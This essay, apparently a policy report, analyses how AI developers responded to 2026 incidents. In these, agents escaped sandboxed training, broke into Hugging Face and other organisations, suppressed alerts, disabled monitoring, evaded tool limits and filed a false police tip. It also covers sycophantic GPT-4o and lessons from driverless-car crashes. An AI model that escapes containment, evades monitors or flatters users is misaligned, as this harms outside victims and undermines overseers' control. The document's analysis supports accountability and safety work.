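The episode seems to have changed who decides on releases. An executive order that month had called for a voluntary arrangement that would let the government examine top models for up to 30 days before release, and had disclaimed any intention to require licences. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's analysis describes the result as licensing in practice. A company that has seen the government pull a rival's product is likely to treat a request almost as an order.

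This change shifted more authority than most of what OpenAI did after July. But in early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing arrangements, so outsiders could not tell whether the tests were demanding or a formality.

The new arrangement also covered the wrong stage to prevent the next incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test ten days after Anthropic's models returned. Officials who examine a model shortly before its launch will not see how the company treats it during training. By 4 December, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals that would let the government block dangerous models, but none had become law. One of them, the SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside the companies, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*.

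### Investigations and the California suit

Hugging Face was the first to put pressure on OpenAI after the attack. In July, it demanded transparency and $100 million worth of compute. OpenAI published many of the attack's details in August. Hugging Face had little power to enforce either demand except by suing, and damages usually depend on the harm done. It found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, and that harm would be hard to value at anything like $100 million. A developer that pays only for the harm an incident causes would pay almost nothing for a near miss.

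By early November, a US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and a coalition of state attorneys general had opened inquiries into the incident, according to Nguyen and colleagues. The attorneys general of California, Alabama, Montana and Florida had also taken separate action.

California moved fastest from investigation to lawsuit. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September and sued on 16 November. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of the more than 80 losses of control it admitted to investigators. No court has tested the claim, and OpenAI may have counted incidents differently for investigators and the public. If the allegation is true, investigators with legal powers learned of about three times as many incidents as the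 public did.

The state is seeking civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, OpenAI's business and the foundation that controls it. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the two would owe a total of $400,000. But courts can also count each misleading communication as a violation. In 2022 a California appeals court did this when it upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson, at $1,250 per violation, for misleading communications about its pelvic implants. Bonta also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about safety, so the penalties could depend far more on the number of misleading statements than on the number of escapes.

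A court order could change OpenAI more than a fine would. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones. A court-appointed monitor with access to OpenAI's internal tests would provide the kind of outside check that the company's August reforms lacked. An order that only required "adequate safeguards" would invite decoupling, since OpenAI could comply by producing a document without changing its practices.

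### Whether liability makes companies hide or change

Developers have a serious objection to this kind of pressure. If a company can lose a lawsuit over what it writes down, its lawyers will tell staff to write less, and the company will learn less from its own failures. The Frontier Model Forum says shared information quickly loses value when participants fear penalties or liability.

California's suit gives this argument some support. Bonta's evidence against OpenAI includes the company's own report that its agents had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring, and its research showing that more capable models are harder to supervise. Bonta would have had less to cite against a rival that had published nothing. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified.

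But OpenAI published both findings after it had received the subpoena, so the threat of a lawsuit did not silence it, at least in those months. The company may have expected to hand over the same facts anyway. If so, the subpoena had already removed the option of secrecy, and OpenAI had less to lose by publishing.

The case for liability is that it gives a company a reason to count the harm to outsiders when it decides how long to pause. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme suggests how companies behave when the harm falls on others and nobody makes them pay for it. According to Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, Andrew King, who studied the programme for years, found that effective schemes rely on clear, impartial evaluation and on either pressure from outside groups or the threat of regulation.

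The two arguments concern different kinds of liability, and the law can separate them. American courts generally do not accept a repair made after an accident as proof that the owner was negligent before it, so a company can fix a fault without admitting negligence. Aviation law goes further by letting the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) compel evidence after a crash while barring its reports from lawsuits for damages. Airlines still pay compensation for deaths, but the official investigation is separate from the lawsuits against them.

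AI developers have no equivalent of the NTSB. METR and Redwood could explain the agents' behaviour, but they could not demand evidence that OpenAI did not offer. California can demand it, but its investigators were building a case, so OpenAI's staff had every reason to answer them carefully. An AI version of the NTSB would need both the power to compel evidence and the protection for its reports. If it had only the protection, companies would benefit from it while still choosing what to disclose.

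## How long the lessons of an accident last

A company can investigate an incident thoroughly and still repeat it years later, once the people who remember it have left or moved to other work. NASA lost Columbia 17 years after Challenger, and BP's Macondo well blew out five years after the Texas City explosion. To measure how quickly lessons fade, researchers check whether organizations that have had more failures have fewer afterward, and whether recent failures reduce later ones more than old failures do.

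### A stock of failures that shrinks

The method comes from aircraft factories, where engineers noticed in the 1930s that each plane took less labour to build as a plant gained experience. Accident researchers treat past failures as experience. If organizations with more past failures later have lower accident rates, after allowing for differences such as size and equipment, the researchers infer that those organizations learned.

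A simple count treats a crash 20 years ago as equal to one last year. To allow for forgetting, researchers shrink the old total each year before adding the new failures:

F(t) = λF(t−1) + f(t)

Here f(t) is the number of new failures in year t, F(t) is the accumulated stock of failures, and λ (lambda) is the share of the stock that survives from one year to the next. λ ranges from 0, where the organization remembers only the current year's failures, to 1, where it forgets none. Researchers typically try many values of λ and keep the one that best fits the later accidents.

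Suppose λ is 0.7 and a company has one serious failure and no others. The lesson loses half its weight in just under two years. After three years it has 34 percent of its original weight (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7), and after five years 17 percent.

The effect on safety also depends on how much a fresh lesson reduces the accident rate. For illustration, the table assumes a reduction of 18 percent. The last column shows another discounting method, in which researchers divide each failure by its age in years.

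| Years since the failure | Weight left if λ is 0.7 | Cut in the accident rate | Weight left if divided by age |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 13% | 100% |
| 3 | 34% | 6% | 33% |
| 5 | 17% | 3% | 20% |
| 17 | 0.2% | Under 0.1% | 6% |

The two methods give nearly the same results at three and five years, but their results differ by a factor of about 25 at 17 years, the time between the Challenger and Columbia accidents. A study that covers only a few years can't show which method is right.

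Estimates of λ also vary widely. In *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings* (1990), Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple estimated that American shipyards in the Second World War kept only about 75 percent of their production knowledge from one month to the next, which leaves 3 percent after a year. Peter Thompson reworked the shipyard figures in 2007 and found a monthly loss of about 4 to 6 percent, which leaves roughly half or more after a year. Both estimates are for workers forgetting how to build ships, and nobody has estimated λ for safety at an AI developer.

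### Airlines, railroads, rockets and mines

Pamela Haunschild and Bilian Ni Sullivan's *Learning from Complexity* (2002) followed American commercial airlines from 1983 to 1997, recording each airline's accidents and lesser incidents and how varied their causes were. Airlines with a wider mix of past causes later had lower accident rates. Haunschild and Sullivan argue that people tend to accept a simple answer, such as blaming the pilot, after a run of similar errors, but search harder when the errors are mixed. Specialist airlines benefited most from this variety. Airlines with a broader business learned more from other airlines' experience and from general improvements in technology.

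Joel Baum and Kristina Dahlin (2007), in *Aspiration Performance and Railroads' Patterns of Learning from Train Wrecks and Crashes*, studied the accident costs of the largest American freight railroads from 1975 to 2001. They assumed that each railroad judges its accident rate against a level it regards as normal. Railroads near that level learned mainly from their own experience, while those far from it learned less from their own experience and more from that of other railroads. If AI developers behave the same way, a company should be most open to outside advice just after a failure much worse than it expected.

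*Failing to Learn?* (2010), by Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai, compares what organizations learned from failed and successful orbital launches worldwide from 1957 to 2004. The organizations learned more from failures, and those lessons faded more slowly. An AI developer that has completed a thousand training runs without a model escaping may therefore have learned less about containment than it thinks.

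Madsen had also studied coal mining in the United States from 1983 to 2006, in *These Lives Will Not Be Lost in Vain* (2009). A single mine has few disasters to learn from, but Madsen found that mining organizations did learn to prevent them, both from their own disasters and from those at other mines.

The sizes of these effects can't be combined into one rate of learning, because the studies measure different things. One measure is a railroad's accident costs, which can fall without any change in the number of crashes, and another is whether a rocket reaches orbit. The effects are more consistent in direction than in size. Most of these organizations improved after failures, so there is no reason to assume that an AI developer will simply absorb a failure without adapting.

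### Recalls that companies chose and recalls they were forced to make

In *The Role of Volition in Organizational Learning* (2004), Haunschild and Mooweon Rhee tested whether companies learn more when they act on their own or when a regulator makes them. They studied every recall by makers of passenger cars sold in the United States from 1966 to 1999. People who choose to fix something may care more about finding the cause, but an order from outside might disrupt a company's habits.

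Voluntary recalls did more than forced ones to reduce later forced recalls. Haunschild and Rhee attribute this at least partly to shallower learning after a forced recall, when a company may do what the regulator ordered and investigate no further.

Early recalls could explain part of the result. A car maker that recalls its defective cars early leaves the regulator fewer defects to find, so forced recalls would fall even if its engineers had learned nothing about design. Some of the recalls called voluntary may also have happened only because the company expected an order.

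The finding complicates the case for outside pressure. If a court orders OpenAI to install a particular safeguard, the company may install it without anyone asking why it was needed. But some outside pressure is still necessary, since a credible threat of an order is one of the reasons companies make voluntary recalls.

### Swings between safety and innovation

In *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting* (2015), Haunschild, Francisco Polidoro and David Chandler argue that forgetting is partly a result of success. They studied drug companies, which have to divide limited attention between developing new medicines and keeping them from harming people. After a serious error, a company concentrates on safety, and its errors become rarer. Managers then worry less about errors and turn back to innovation. The safety lessons fade, another serious error follows, and the company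 concentrates on safety again.

On this account, a long record without errors can be a warning sign. The longer it lasts, the harder it is for a company's safety staff to defend their budget, because nobody can point to the accidents they prevented. Haunschild and her co-authors attribute the fading of a lesson to people turning to work that interests them more, whereas a λ of 0.7 means that the lesson fades at the same rate whatever the company does.

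Relaxing the focus on safety some time after an accident can be reasonable. A drug company that worried only about safety would never release a medicine, and patients would suffer as a result. But managers make a mistake when they cut a precaution because it has been working. A company can protect against this by making some precautions automatic, so they keep operating after people stop thinking about the accident.

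### What these studies cannot show

Accidents often fall by chance after a bad year. Suppose a company has two serious incidents a year on average and never learns from them. In about one year in 19 it will have five or more. After a year with five, the best forecast for the next year is still two, so its incidents would probably fall by more than half. A safety programme introduced at the end of the bad year would seem to have worked.

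Adding up failures over many years reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Researchers often compare each company with its own average to avoid confusing careful companies with careless ones. But if a company had most of its accidents early in the study, its later accident counts must fall below its average, whether or not it learned. The studies also leave out some of the worst learners. A rocket programme that keeps failing may be cancelled, and the ones that remain will appear to learn well.

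Under-reporting affects some industries more than others. A failed rocket launch or a death in a mine is hard to conceal, but a minor incident at an airline enters the record only if somebody reports it. After an accident, safety may seem to improve because frightened staff report fewer incidents, or seem to worsen because conscientious staff report more.

Incident counts at AI developers already depend on how hard the developer looks for incidents. OpenAI has been reviewing its models' past activity since July, and by late October it had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The number of known incidents has risen sharply because of this review, so a regression on those numbers would make it appear that the break-in had made OpenAI less safe.

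These results are hard to apply to AI mainly because developers replace models much faster than airlines replace aircraft. Airlines fly the same aircraft for decades, so a lesson about a faulty part stays useful until the part is gone. If an AI developer loses 30 percent of a lesson with each new model and releases three models a year, about 34 percent of the lesson will remain after one year. Lessons that depend little on any particular model, such as a rule about which computers may connect to the internet, should last longer. A test tuned to one model's way of cheating could be useless on the next.

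### The escape of 20 September

On 20 September, 33 days after OpenAI published its August reforms, another of its agents gained access to the live internet during training. The agent was doing a search exercise, and its internet traffic was supposed to go to a stored copy of the web. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), it found a gap in the company's filtering of web-address lookups and reached a public chatbot service.

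There may have been another lapse that weekend. Kahn reports that the research firm Transluce AI found evidence that an OpenAI agent might have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September. OpenAI had not responded to questions about it.

The new monitors flagged the escape in 15 minutes, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). But the system that should then have automatically stopped the run failed, and the model kept going for another two and a half hours. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) also reported that the "kill switch" had failed.

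This was the first public test of the 30-minute rule. If the alert was serious enough for the rule to apply, and staff couldn't show that it was false, they should have paused the run within about 45 minutes of the escape. The run stopped about two hours and 45 minutes after the escape, two hours past that limit. This was still faster than in July, when responders took five and a half hours after the alert to begin stopping runs.

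OpenAI explained the failure in terms of its safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. In it, OpenAI had assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet, which was wrong, and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded, which was right. Neither assumption, as OpenAI stated them, covered what would happen after detection, when the company lost most of its time.

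In both the July and September escapes, agents used a network service that the sandbox needed for its ordinary work. This similarity makes a simple explanation tempting. OpenAI could close this route and risk an agent finding another, or it could ask why training runs needed to be near the internet at all.

### The second pause

OpenAI stopped the run and then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any work in which those models used tools. This pause was wider than the summer one, which had covered reinforcement learning on models the company planned to deploy. OpenAI said the pause would last until it had confirmed the repair and attacked the system again to find other weaknesses.

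OpenAI also disclosed the escape within five days, on 25 September. It had committed to this kind of disclosure on 16 September in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which set out how the company would track, investigate and publish cases of bad behaviour by its models. The framework is voluntary, and it came with six reports on behaviour from the previous six months. OpenAI held its annual developer conference four days after the disclosure, so it had an obvious reason to delay the announcement briefly.

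On 28 September, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that nobody predicted. The paper's guidelines cover technical safeguards, daily operations and the investigation of incidents.

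If OpenAI makes such safety cases compulsory, this could become the most important change to come out of 2026. It would put the burden of proof on the people who want to train a model, as the 30-minute rule does for severe alerts. But "should be required" is a recommendation, and the company was still working on the framework that would turn it into a rule. The effect would also depend on who reviews the safety case, because a training team that writes and approves its own would keep the authority to decide whether to train.

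### How training resumed

OpenAI resumed training its most advanced models on 1 October, three days after that post and at most eleven days after the second pause began. It did not announce this until 23 October.

According to Reuters, OpenAI's two main changes were to block the training environment's access to the internet and to have teams of AI agents try to break out of it. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company said it had fixed before training resumed. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* calls the result an "offline world". The test agents also looked for ways to communicate between tasks that were supposed to be separate, which is how the July attack had spread.

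OpenAI had twice tried to give agents a controlled substitute for internet access, and both times agents found a way around it. This time it cut off the internet, which went further than closing a gap because it changed the rule that had made such gaps dangerous. Argyris and Schön call this kind of change double-loop learning.

Outsiders can confirm one small part of this account. The test agents found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, that attackers could have used to run their own code on other people's systems. Brotli's maintainers have since released corrected versions and published a record of the flaw. The exercise therefore found at least one real problem, but the agents may have missed other ways out that a more capable model might find.

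It is less clear what happened to the largest planned run, which OpenAI had put on hold by August. The announcement that frontier training had resumed could include it, but Reuters doesn't mention it separately. The run may have restarted on 1 October, or later, or in a different form.

The evidence behind the decision also differs from what OpenAI had promised. In August, the company said it would validate its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment before going ahead with the largest run. The tests it described in October measure how hard it is for a model to get past the safeguards, but provide little evidence about whether it would still try. OpenAI may have had good evidence of alignment that it didn't publish with the announcement. Its *How we measure alignment* (2026), which discusses the strengths and limits of its methods, appeared on 3 December, two months after training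 restarted.

Containment protects outsiders only during training, because customers give a released model access to the internet so that it can do things there. Developers still have reason to rely on containment, since engineers can test it by attacking it, while nobody knows how to prove that a model is aligned. A company that waited for that proof might never train another model.

### Whether monitoring grew

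OpenAI did expand its monitoring. The August rule covered reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools, and OpenAI added customer use of GPT-6 Astra when it released that model. By late October it was monitoring every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as Astra, according to OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). The later statement isn't limited to tool use, but it applies only to more capable models, so it's unclear whether OpenAI still monitors models between Sol and Astra as closely as it promised in August.

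The system now has four automated layers. OpenAI tests it against recordings of past incidents and simulated attacks, and audits samples of its current traffic. Testing on recordings is a sensible way to preserve a lesson, because each new version of the monitor has to pass a test based on the July attack, even if everyone who worked on the incident has left.

METR and Redwood reported on 22 October that they had found gaps in the monitoring system as it stood in July. OpenAI replied that it had patched all the gaps affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the fixes.

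OpenAI also worked on the part that failed in September. On 9 November it announced Control Room, which its *Safety* page describes as a way to track and stop AI workloads. Nine days later it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, an overview of its safeguards. Work now stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet, and research workloads can be halted within 35 seconds of an order, according to a Japanese news report on the overview, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

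A shutdown that takes thirty-five seconds is better than one that takes two and a half hours, but that time is counted only from when someone gives the order. In June, on-call staff knew about the agents' message board and advised that the run could continue, so a faster switch would have made no difference. The automatic stop matters more because it doesn't depend on a tired engineer with a plausible reason to wait. But it covers only one kind of problem, and the September shutdown was also supposed to be automatic.

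### The framework that has not changed

OpenAI said in August that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. In early December, the April 2025 version still appeared to be current. The delay isn't a serious fault, since a hurried rewrite could be worse than a slow one, and the company has published much of what might go into the new version.

But OpenAI has not yet rewritten the framework to include its other reforms. It has described its monitoring, offline training and ideas about safety cases in blog posts, which a company can quietly stop following. Until the new rules are in the framework, a manager can relax one of them without amending anything, and an outsider will find it hard to say what rule the company broke.

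### Which changes have passed a deadline

On 5 November, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Cyber, a model for cybersecurity work. The launch is a useful test because the July attack began in an evaluation of hacking ability, and a company in a hurry to sell such a model would be tempted to relax the precautions around it. The table updates the 3 September assessment for the measures that were still open.

| Measure | State in early December | Lasting cost? | Passed a product deadline? | Verified by an outsider? |
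|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wider monitoring | In use and extended | Yes | Yes | Only the July version |
| Isolation of training | Failed in September, then moved offline | Yes | Yes, in its new form | No |
| 30-minute alert rule | Fast alert but late stop in September | Small | Not shown | No |
| Hold on the largest run | Probably over | No | Not shown | No |
| Reports on misalignment | Used for the September escape | Small | Yes | No |
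| Safety case before each run | Recommended | Not yet | No | No |
| Rewritten Preparedness Framework | Apparently unpublished | Not yet | No | No |

A "yes" in the deadline column means the measure was still in place after a launch or another date when dropping it would have been convenient. This is a weaker test than whether the measure held up a launch. OpenAI hadn't had to choose publicly between releasing GPT-6 Cyber and keeping a safeguard, and nobody outside the company knows whether any of these measures delayed the model.

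Wider monitoring is still the strongest candidate for an adaptation. It has continued through two launches, and on 3 December OpenAI described it as normal practice. Offline training is the next strongest. It has been in place for less time, but it replaced a safeguard that failed, and a company that only wanted to look careful could have patched the old one. Neither measure has yet had an outside check of its current version.

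The September pause is also some evidence that OpenAI still remembered the July attack. The escape harmed far fewer people than the attack did, yet OpenAI responded with a wider halt. If it had already forgotten July, it would have fixed the filter and restarted the run. But OpenAI had forgotten very little by then, because investigators were asking questions and the incident was in the news every week.

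For the same reason, the record up to December can't show how fast OpenAI forgets. At a λ of 0.7 a year, a lesson from July would have about 87 percent of its weight in early December, and the September escape would have added to it, so even a forgetful company should still be monitoring its models. The July lesson would fall to half its weight by the summer of 2028, after many more launches. By then, some of the engineers who rebuilt the training environment will have left, and a colleague will want to know why training has to happen offline.

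## How other AI developers responded to their own failures

OpenAI's record alone can't show why the company kept some changes and dropped others, because in 2026 it had money, close rivals, a safety mission and several sets of investigators all at once. Other developers have failed under different conditions, including two that built driverless cars. Both of those programmes have ended, so their records are complete.

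### Uber and Cruise

On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across a road at night. The NTSB found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but kept changing its classification of her, and that its software did not account for pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks. Uber had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking and had cut the safety operators in each car from two to one. Five days before the accident, Robbie Miller, a manager, had warned executives by email that the test cars were often in accidents.

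Uber immediately stopped its road tests in every city. It resumed nine months later with a few cars in Pittsburgh, at low speeds, with two operators in each and Volvo's automatic braking switched on. No similar accident followed. In December 2020 Uber, which was losing money heavily in the pandemic, handed the unit to a competitor, Aurora, and invested $400 million in it. Uber's new precautions had lasted two years, but it had never launched a commercial service, so it is unclear whether they would have lasted through a launch.

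On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco knocked a woman into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, reported that more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company met regulators the next day. Staff tried to play a video of the accident at those meetings, sometimes over a poor internet connection, but didn't mention the dragging aloud. The public learned of it on 24 October, when California suspended Cruise's permits.

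Cruise stopped its driverless service nationwide two days later. Within about five weeks of the accident, it had corrected the software and recalled all 950 cars. Concealing what happened did the company more lasting damage. Chief executive Kyle Vogt resigned, Cruise laid off about a quarter of its staff, and it later admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report. By the summer of 2024, it was testing again in three cities with safety drivers. General Motors, which owned most of Cruise, stopped funding robotaxis that December after spending more than $10 billion.

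Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators. Cruise's managers believed that robotaxis would save lives, and that summer they had bought a newspaper advertisement calling humans terrible drivers. People who believe their product will save lives can easily come to see a regulator as an obstacle to safety.

### A flattering model and an abusive one

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users. People posted replies in which it praised absurd business ideas and congratulated someone on stopping their medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April, three days after finishing its release, and published a detailed account on 2 May. Some of its testers had felt before the launch that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the measurements looked good. OpenAI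 had also added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which tends to reward agreement.

OpenAI promised to block future launches over behaviour problems even when the metrics looked good. This was double-loop learning, at least in principle, because it changed what could stop a launch. OpenAI later reported that its next main model, GPT-5, gave flattering replies less than 6 percent of the time in a test designed to provoke them, down from 14.5 percent. But when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, so many customers missed the old model that OpenAI brought it back within days for paying customers. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. By then, several families had sued over conversations with it.

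xAI's chatbot, Grok, failed more offensively. On 8 July 2025 it praised Hitler in posts on the social network X. xAI had given it new instructions, which included not being afraid to offend people who are politically correct, and these were live for about 16 hours. The company turned off Grok's text replies on X, removed the instructions and apologized on 12 July. It had launched its next model, Grok 4, on the evening after the posts.

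Less than eight weeks earlier, Grok had started bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI blamed an unauthorized change to Grok's instructions, and promised to review every change to them and have staff monitor Grok around the clock. The July instructions went live anyway, so either they passed the review or the review didn't cover them.

Around the start of 2026, people on X used Grok to turn photographs of real women, and some of children, into sexualized images. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualized images in 11 days. On 9 January xAI limited the image tool on X to paying customers. Indonesia and Malaysia then blocked Grok, and Britain's media regulator opened an investigation. On 14 January xAI announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in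 revealing clothes. When Reuters reporters tested Grok in late January, using photographs of colleagues who they said had not consented, it still produced sexualized images for 29 of 43 prompts.

### The break-ins that Anthropic went looking for

Anthropic found break-ins by its own models only because OpenAI had disclosed one. Anthropic began searching 141,006 test runs on 23 July, according to its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In three hacking exercises, Claude models had reached the internet through a misconfigured environment and entered the systems of three real organizations. Opus 4.7 attacked a company with the same name as the exercise's fictional target. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran during the roughly one hour it was online.

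Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on the day the search began and identified the three incidents the next day. It told the evaluation company and the victims on 27 July, and the public on 30 July. The two victims it could reach had noticed nothing. The earliest of these incidents dated from April. In August, while gathering records for METR, staff found transcripts that the search had missed, which contained a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic had published the first three cases within a week of finding them, but it had taken up to seven months to notice the break-ins. After finding the fourth, it widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe.

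Anthropic's internal hacking tests were running again by the end of August. The company had also paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks, and some were still paused. Several of the changes it made during that period seem likely to last. A new monitor blocks a model's escape attempts before they run, ends the task and alerts a person. Outside evaluators must check that a challenge can be solved, which may not have been true of every task in ExploitGym. They must also write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access", because the second statement may be false, as it was in this incident.

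In July Anthropic had described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, but it revised that view on 9 September. Its researchers had rerun the models from points in the original transcripts, changing the evidence the models saw. Mythos 5 kept attacking when given clearer evidence that the internet was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributed the break-ins partly to recklessness and partly to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. OpenAI made a similar change in its diagnosis, from security to misalignment, and took about as long.

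The new diagnosis led to tests that a security repair would not have required. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time. One of Anthropic's newer monitors, which reads a model's reasoning afterward, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it classified everything as simulated based on that reasoning. The live monitors reliably caught the behaviour. Newer models evidently behave better, but Anthropic still depends on containment to prevent them from accessing other people's computers.

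Anthropic started some of its largest reforms before it knew of any break-in, so learning of the break-ins cannot explain those reforms. In April it froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month, found problems in more than a tenth of them, and began moving roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. But it overlooked tests run by outside companies, where the break-ins happened, which suggests that a cautious company can miss one danger because it is busy with another.

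The UK's AI Security Institute had a similar incident during tests for which it had deliberately left internet access on. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute no longer leaves internet access on by default.

### A false tip about a murder

On 18 July 2026 a smaller Anthropic model, Claude Haiku 4.5, submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Its task was to invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days later, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached them. It was a near miss because a spam filter that Anthropic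 had no part in kept detectives from spending time on the tip.

Anthropic took so long partly because it began with hacking tests and looked for incidents as serious as the break-ins before moving on to lesser ones. That order was reasonable, but it left the police uninformed about a form that had their name on it. The police said in a statement that technology companies must take steps to stop their systems from submitting false information to law enforcement.

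Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published two days after the company told the police, lists the tip as one of four kinds of misbehaviour. In other cases, Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, bypassed token or fee requirements to reach data, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its browsing tool. Some of the websites involved belonged to federal, state and local agencies, and the company briefed the White House. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

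Anthropic nevertheless cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) reported that the ban would last until the company had confirmed that its new tools catch such behaviour reliably, so Anthropic decides when to lift it. The company said the tools had blocked every case in the report. Such a broad response to small harms suggests that the summer's break-ins had made the company quicker to halt activities. The tip is not evidence that the July reforms failed, because Haiku sent it five days before the review began.

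### Meta's short statement

Meta disclosed on 5 August 2026 that one of its models had broken into another organization during a test. It was the third developer to report such a breach within about two weeks, according to TechSpot's *Meta becomes the third AI giant in two weeks*. The evaluator was Irregular, which had also built the environment behind Anthropic's break-ins. Meta said the model had exploited a security flaw in a third-party service, much as other companies' models had done, in a statement reported in Deccan Chronicle's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026).

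Moon (2026) reported in *Meta claims its own AI also hacked into a third-party service* that Meta attributed the model's internet access to a mistake by its evaluation partner. Anthropic also mentioned a misunderstanding with Irregular, but wrote that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". Meta said it was investigating, and by early September it had not announced a pause.

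### The cases side by side

In the table, the first delay runs from the failure until the company recognized it, and the second from then until the company told the public.

| Case | Delay before the company knew | Delay before it told the public | What stopped, and for how long | Lasting change | Similar failure later? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, Tempe death, 2018 | None | None | All road tests, nine months | Two operators per car, braking on, until the 2020 sale | None reported |
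| Cruise, pedestrian dragged, 2023 | Hours | 22 days | Driverless service, permanently | New leaders, then closure in 2024 | None reported |
| OpenAI, flattering GPT-4o, 2025 | About two days | A day or two | The update, permanently | Behaviour alone can block a launch | In part, since GPT-4o stayed on sale |
| xAI, Grok's Hitler posts, 2025 | Up to 16 hours | Public at once; explanation after four days | Text replies on X, briefly | New instructions | A different failure within six months |
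| xAI, Grok's sexualized images, 2026 | Unclear | Public at once | Some image editing, from January | Partial restrictions | Yes, within weeks |
| Anthropic, four break-ins, 2026 | Three to seven months for the dated cases | Six days for the first three | Hacking tests, briefly in-house; riskier training, several weeks | Live blocking monitors; rules for evaluators | None as severe found by October |
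| Anthropic, false police tip, 2026 | Under 12 weeks | Not published | Live internet in internal evaluations, open-ended | Too early to tell | Too early to tell |
| Meta, break-in, 2026 | Not published | Not published | Nothing announced | Not published | Not published |

The companies whose failures took place in public stopped something within hours or days. The Tempe death was on the news that evening, and anyone with an account on X could read Grok's posts. The break-ins happened during tests that nobody was watching closely, and months passed before the developers responded. Cruise is the exception, because it knew about its accident within hours but outsiders had not seen the most important part.

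### Money, beliefs, rivals or pressure

Outside pressure is the best-supported explanation for how developers responded, mainly because of the two Grok failures. xAI had the same owner, much the same beliefs and the same rivals both times. In July 2025 governments did little to it, and within a week the US Defense Department announced a contract with the company worth up to $200 million. xAI corrected Grok's instructions and carried on. In January 2026 several governments acted within days, and xAI restricted a feature that people were using heavily and in some cases paying for. Cruise's response also fits this explanation, since it kept its driverless cars running for three weeks after its accident and stopped them only after California suspended its permits. Pressure did less to make the fix work well, as Reuters found when it tested Grok.

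Comparing Anthropic with Meta similarly helps show whether founding beliefs affect how a company responds. They used the same evaluator and disclosed break-ins six days apart, and both could afford whatever reforms they wanted. Meta issued a statement, while Anthropic searched its old records, published at length, corrected itself and gave METR at least eight weeks of wide access. OpenAI had allowed its investigators six days on site. One would expect Anthropic to do more than Meta if its people mean what they say about the company's purpose.

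Executives' public positions are not a reliable guide to whether their companies will pause training. eNCA's *Anthropic's models gained unauthorised 'real-world' access during testing* reported that Dario Amodei signed the July "Pacing the Frontier" statement and Sam Altman did not. Both of their companies paused training that summer. Meta's chief scientist also signed the statement, but Meta announced no pause.

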